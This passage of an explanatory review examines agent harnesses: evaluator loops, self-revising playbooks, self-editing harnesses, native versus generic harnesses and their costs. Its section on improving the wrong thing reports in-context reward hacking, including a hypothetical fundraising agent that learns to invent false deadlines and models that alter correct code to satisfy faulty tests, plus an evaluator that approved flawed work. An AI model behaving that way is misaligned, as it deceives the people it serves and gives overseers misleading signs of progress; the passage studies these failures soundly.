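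The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. In early runs, it found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. Some of the harness's later success therefore came from the engineer's judgement, supplied as context in the prompt.

For web pages, both agents received four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The first pages were already better than unprompted ones, before the evaluator had given any feedback. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but the engineer sometimes preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

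For whole applications, a third agent first expanded a short request into a detailed plan. The builder and evaluator then agreed on tests for each stage, and the evaluator used the running program through a browser. When asked for a program for making retro video games, a single agent built one, but its game ignored the player's input. The full harness produced a playable game, though one level had a wall that the engineer could not jump over.

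The browser gave the evaluator external feedback that it might not have got from rereading the code, such as a button doing nothing when clicked. The comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed, because each system was run only once and the full harness also had a plan for 16 features. The full harness cost over 20 times as much, at $200 compared with $9, according to Nextpoint's *Article Review*, which summarises a commentary on the experiment.

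Newer models needed fewer of these parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish when it seemed to be running out of room in its context window, so an earlier harness periodically started a fresh agent with written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the engineer dropped the restarts. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluation to the end. In a test that produced music software, the evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. On tasks the builder could already do reliably, evaluation only added to the cost.

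### Playbooks that grow with experience

Anthropic's engineer revised the evaluator's instructions by hand. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of revision with a system called ACE. ACE maintains a "playbook" of short entries, such as strategies and common mistakes, and adds it to the model's input.

One model acts as generator, reflector and curator. The generator attempts a task and notes which playbook entries helped or misled it. The reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons. The curator turns the lessons into new or revised entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it was helpful or harmful.

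ACE edits individual memory entries because a model that rewrites its whole memory can lose most of it. In one run of an earlier system, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as just 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory. Summer Yue's email agent lost her instruction in a similar way.

On AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated applications such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. Without access to the correct answers, ACE reached 57.2%, because it could observe whether its code ran successfully.

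The results were less consistent where the model had no such signal. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.3% when the reflector had the correct answers, but only to 71.1% when it did not. When ACE updated its playbook during the test, without correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. On financial calculations, however, ACE gained 15.5 points even without the answers.

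### Harnesses that edit themselves

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model edit more of its harness, including its rules for recovering from errors and its limits on tool use. The system runs the model on "held-in" tasks, which the benchmark's tests mark as passed or failed, and groups the failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, each meant to fix one cause.

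Every edit has to pass a regression test, which programmers use to check that a change has not broken something that worked. The system runs the edited harness on the held-in tasks and on a second, "held-out" set, whose records the model never sees. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, it accepts an edit only when

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0, and at least one of them is greater than 0

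An edit that gains six passes on the held-in tasks but loses one on the held-out tasks fails the test. The system merges the successful edits and starts again.

The edits are mostly simple practical advice. One added an instruction for MiniMax M2.5 to create a first version of the required file as early as possible. Another interrupted it after 50 tool messages with an instruction to summarise its evidence and choose a small next step. Qwen3.5 received a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged.

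These are the held-out pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line:

| Model | Before | After | Extra passes in 42 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.8% | 38.1% | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 6 |

The percentages come from 21 tasks, each tried twice. They are somewhat optimistic because the held-out scores helped decide which edits were kept. If every attempt had a 40% chance of success, an edit with no effect would still pass the regression test about 28% of the time. With several proposals per round, some edits will pass by luck, and their chance gains will raise the final score.

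The largest gains are too big to be due to chance. On 90 held-out AppWorld tasks, GLM-5's score rose from 41.1% to 77.8%. On the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it rose only from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one extra pass in 66 attempts. The starting harness was deliberately minimal, so some edits may have added instructions that an experienced developer would have included from the start.

A fairer test scores a harness on tasks that weren't used to select it. In *Raven* (2026), a system chose a harness for Qwen3.6-27B using training tasks, then ran it on separate test tasks. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, but the gain on SWE-bench Verified, which had only 26 test tasks, was too uncertain to meet the study's criterion.

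### Revisions that did not carry over

The largest controlled test, in Lehmann and Vahdati's *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), found a much smaller benefit. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on a coloured grid in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

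Each model wrote a harness from a minimal starting point and used it to play five development games. In each of two rounds that followed, it received its code, scores and records of play, and could revise the harness. The researchers ran all three versions on the development games and on 20 others that never influenced the revisions. With 27 independently built harnesses, this made 27 × 3 × 25 = 2,025 evaluations.

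After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average gain could be useful or zero. Fifteen harnesses improved and 12 got worse. One built by GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 29.2 to 53.6. Another, built by the same model at a higher effort setting, fell from 44.0 to 22.0 as its cost per game dropped from $31 to $7.

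Some of these changes are noise. When the researchers ran one unchanged harness ten times, its score had a standard deviation of 4 points. But repeated runs confirmed one of the large gains and one of the large losses.

The models could have kept an earlier version, but none did. When the researchers chose whichever of the three versions had scored best on the development games, the held-out gain rose to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. The number of harnesses that got worse fell from 12 to 5. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new test. The result may explain why *Self-Harness* and *Raven* report steadier gains, since both systems compare candidates before adopting one.

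Tycho, a harness developed with human guidance, scored 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5. The harnesses that Opus 5 built and revised itself averaged 40 on 20 of those games at the same setting. Tycho gave the model access to a complete record of play and called the model roughly 600 to 1,060 times per game, while Opus 5's own harnesses relied mainly on fixed code and called the model 14 to 18 times.

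GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, scored 92.6 to 97.6 with harnesses it had built itself, but 99.9 with a simple harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, so it hardly needed an elaborate one.

### Writing an update and using one

A harness update can fail because its advice is poor or because the model does not follow good advice. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by testing many combinations of one model to write the updates and another to solve the tasks.

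The choice of model to write the updates made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst update-writing models differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. In one case, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly the same procedure for a data-processing task, and either version enabled Opus to solve it.

The model that received the updates mattered more. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, using the best of three update writers for each model:

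| Model solving the tasks | Pass rate before | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of moderate ability benefit most. They suggest that the strong models had little room to improve, though Opus still failed a quarter of the tasks. The weakest model often didn't use the new material. On SkillsBench, where agents can load written procedures called skills, Qwen3-32B loaded one in 25% of its attempts and followed it in 14% of those. Opus loaded one in 96% and followed it in 76%. Qwen3-32B also drifted from the instructions as a task went on.

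The pattern is less consistent on the other benchmarks. On SkillsBench, Haiku gained 15.1 points, but Qwen3-235B, which had gained most on SWE-bench, gained only 1.1. Qwen loaded skills as often as Opus did but followed them about half as often. A developer therefore has to test an update on the model that will use it.

### Generic and native harnesses

A model that learned to work in its developer's own harness, like OpenAI's Codex models, might do worse in a generic one. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, examined this using data from Ramp, a business software company. Ramp had run coding agents in their native harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a command line. These are the models with the smallest and largest losses, along with their scores on a general index of AI ability:

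| Model | Ability index | Native | Generic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across 13 models, those with higher index scores tended to lose less. The relationship is weak (p = 0.051), and the index accounts for about 30% of the variation. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score, but their losses differ by nine points. The two strongest models in the table come from Anthropic, so the result might partly reflect how each company trains its models and builds its harness.

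*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) also found small average differences between native and generic harnesses on 80 private coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in its native harness and 50.0% in the generic one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4%, respectively. In its native harness, Opus did 9.0 points worse on tasks from software projects but 23.7 points better on programming contest problems, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data, and only 19 were contest problems.

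*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study at Shandong University that also measured random variation. The researchers ran five models in three harnesses on nearly 500 software tasks. The most elaborate and the simplest harness had success rates equivalent to within five points, while the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness and rerunning the same harness each changed whether an agent solved a task about 13% of the time.

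A generic harness still has to manage the model's input. Wang (2026) varied individual harness components across 176 settings in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Shortening old material helped most when the model had little room for input, mostly because it kept runs from exceeding the limit and failing. An explicit planning step made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger models it mainly saved money.

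### What the loops cost

Harnesses with similar success rates can differ greatly in the number of tokens they use. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three open-source harnesses and found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran the model Kimi K3 in 12 configurations on 30 tasks, using a platform that Runta sells.

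| Source | Difference in success | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Golev | 0–8 points | Up to 40 times the tokens per solved task |
| Dickson | Two of three harnesses within 5 points | Up to 3 times the cost per task |
| Arjmandi | About 1 point | Generic harness 1.2–1.6 times as costly per solved task |
| Runta | 50.0–66.7% passed | Median of $1.05–$18.34 per task |

Arjmandi's cost figures are uncertain because 58 runs have no usage records. With Opus, the generic harness could have cost between 0.7 and 2.3 times as much as the native one, depending on which harness the unrecorded spending belongs to. In Runta's test, Claude Code was the most expensive harness but passed 19 tasks, one fewer than Codex, which cost $3.47 per task.

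Loops can also take hours. Anthropic's design runs lasted up to four hours, and building the music software took about four hours and cost $124. An agent may waste some of that time if it does not recognise that it has finished. Arjmandi's harness stopped 81 runs at the time limit, and 22 of them had already produced a working solution.

Systems that revise their own instructions also need time and many attempts before they do any useful work. On AppWorld, ACE needed 357 attempts and about 2.6 hours to build its playbook, while GEPA needed 1,434 attempts and 15 hours. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), in which agents also revise the procedure for learning, reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE. A long playbook makes each later call longer, but servers can store and reuse the part that does not change. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse reduced the cost of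 ACE's input by 82.6%.

### When a loop improves the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking is when a model learns to earn a high score in a way its developers did not want. A loop can produce similar behaviour, called in-context reward hacking, in a model with fixed weights. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that models can adapt to a reward through context and feedback while in use.

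Suppose a charity has an agent write fundraising emails, and the harness adds each email and its donation rate to the model's input. An honest email gets 2%, one that stresses urgency gets 3%, and one with an invented deadline gets 5%. The next draft is likely to contain another false deadline, because the deceptive email in the input had the highest donation rate. Nobody asked for deception, and a person who read only the donation rates would see steady improvement.

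The theory of in-context alignment predicts this, because the network moves towards high-scoring attempts whatever the score measures. A more capable model may find the harmful strategy sooner.

*COBALT* (2026) tested a simple form of the problem by giving coding models feedback from incorrect tests. Unlike the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, these models could change their programs but not the tests, so a model with a correct program had to keep it despite repeated reports of failure. Even recent models often changed their programs to satisfy the incorrect tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

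A loop that relies on external feedback can make a correct program wrong if the tests are wrong or omit something important, which limits the argument for such feedback. The risk lasts longer when a system writes lessons into its own harness, since a harmful shortcut can then affect every later task. The regression test in *Self-Harness* would accept an edit that raised the pass rate by ignoring a safety rule, unless one of the tasks checked that rule. Its developers say that higher-stakes changes need stronger tests than the pass rate alone.

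### Effects that these records cannot separate

Most of these studies compare whole systems, so it is unclear which part produced the gain. Huang and Yang do not report testing their loop with a plain request to try again in place of the bug report, using the same number of calls. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the criticism helped beyond the extra reasoning. Anthropic's engineer removed components one at a time, but judged the results personally and published no repeated trials.

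The same model often builds a harness and then works inside it, so a low score could come from either the harness or the model's play. To separate the two, Lehmann and Vahdati swapped some harnesses between models. Claude Sonnet's harnesses still scored close to zero when GPT-5.6 Sol played, so the harnesses caused the low scores. Sol's harnesses did not help two weaker models, Terra and Luna, so the problem was how those models played. The researchers did not test Sol in a harness built by Terra.

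Public benchmarks add another uncertainty, because a model's training data may include the tasks or advice about them. The ARC-AGI-3 games in that study were public, and so were the tasks in *Self-Harness*. Arjmandi avoided this problem by using private tasks and contest problems published after the models' training data ended, but other researchers cannot rerun the private tasks. Repeating experiments is also expensive. Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment cost at least $18,000, and they estimate that running every harness ten times would have cost about $145,000.
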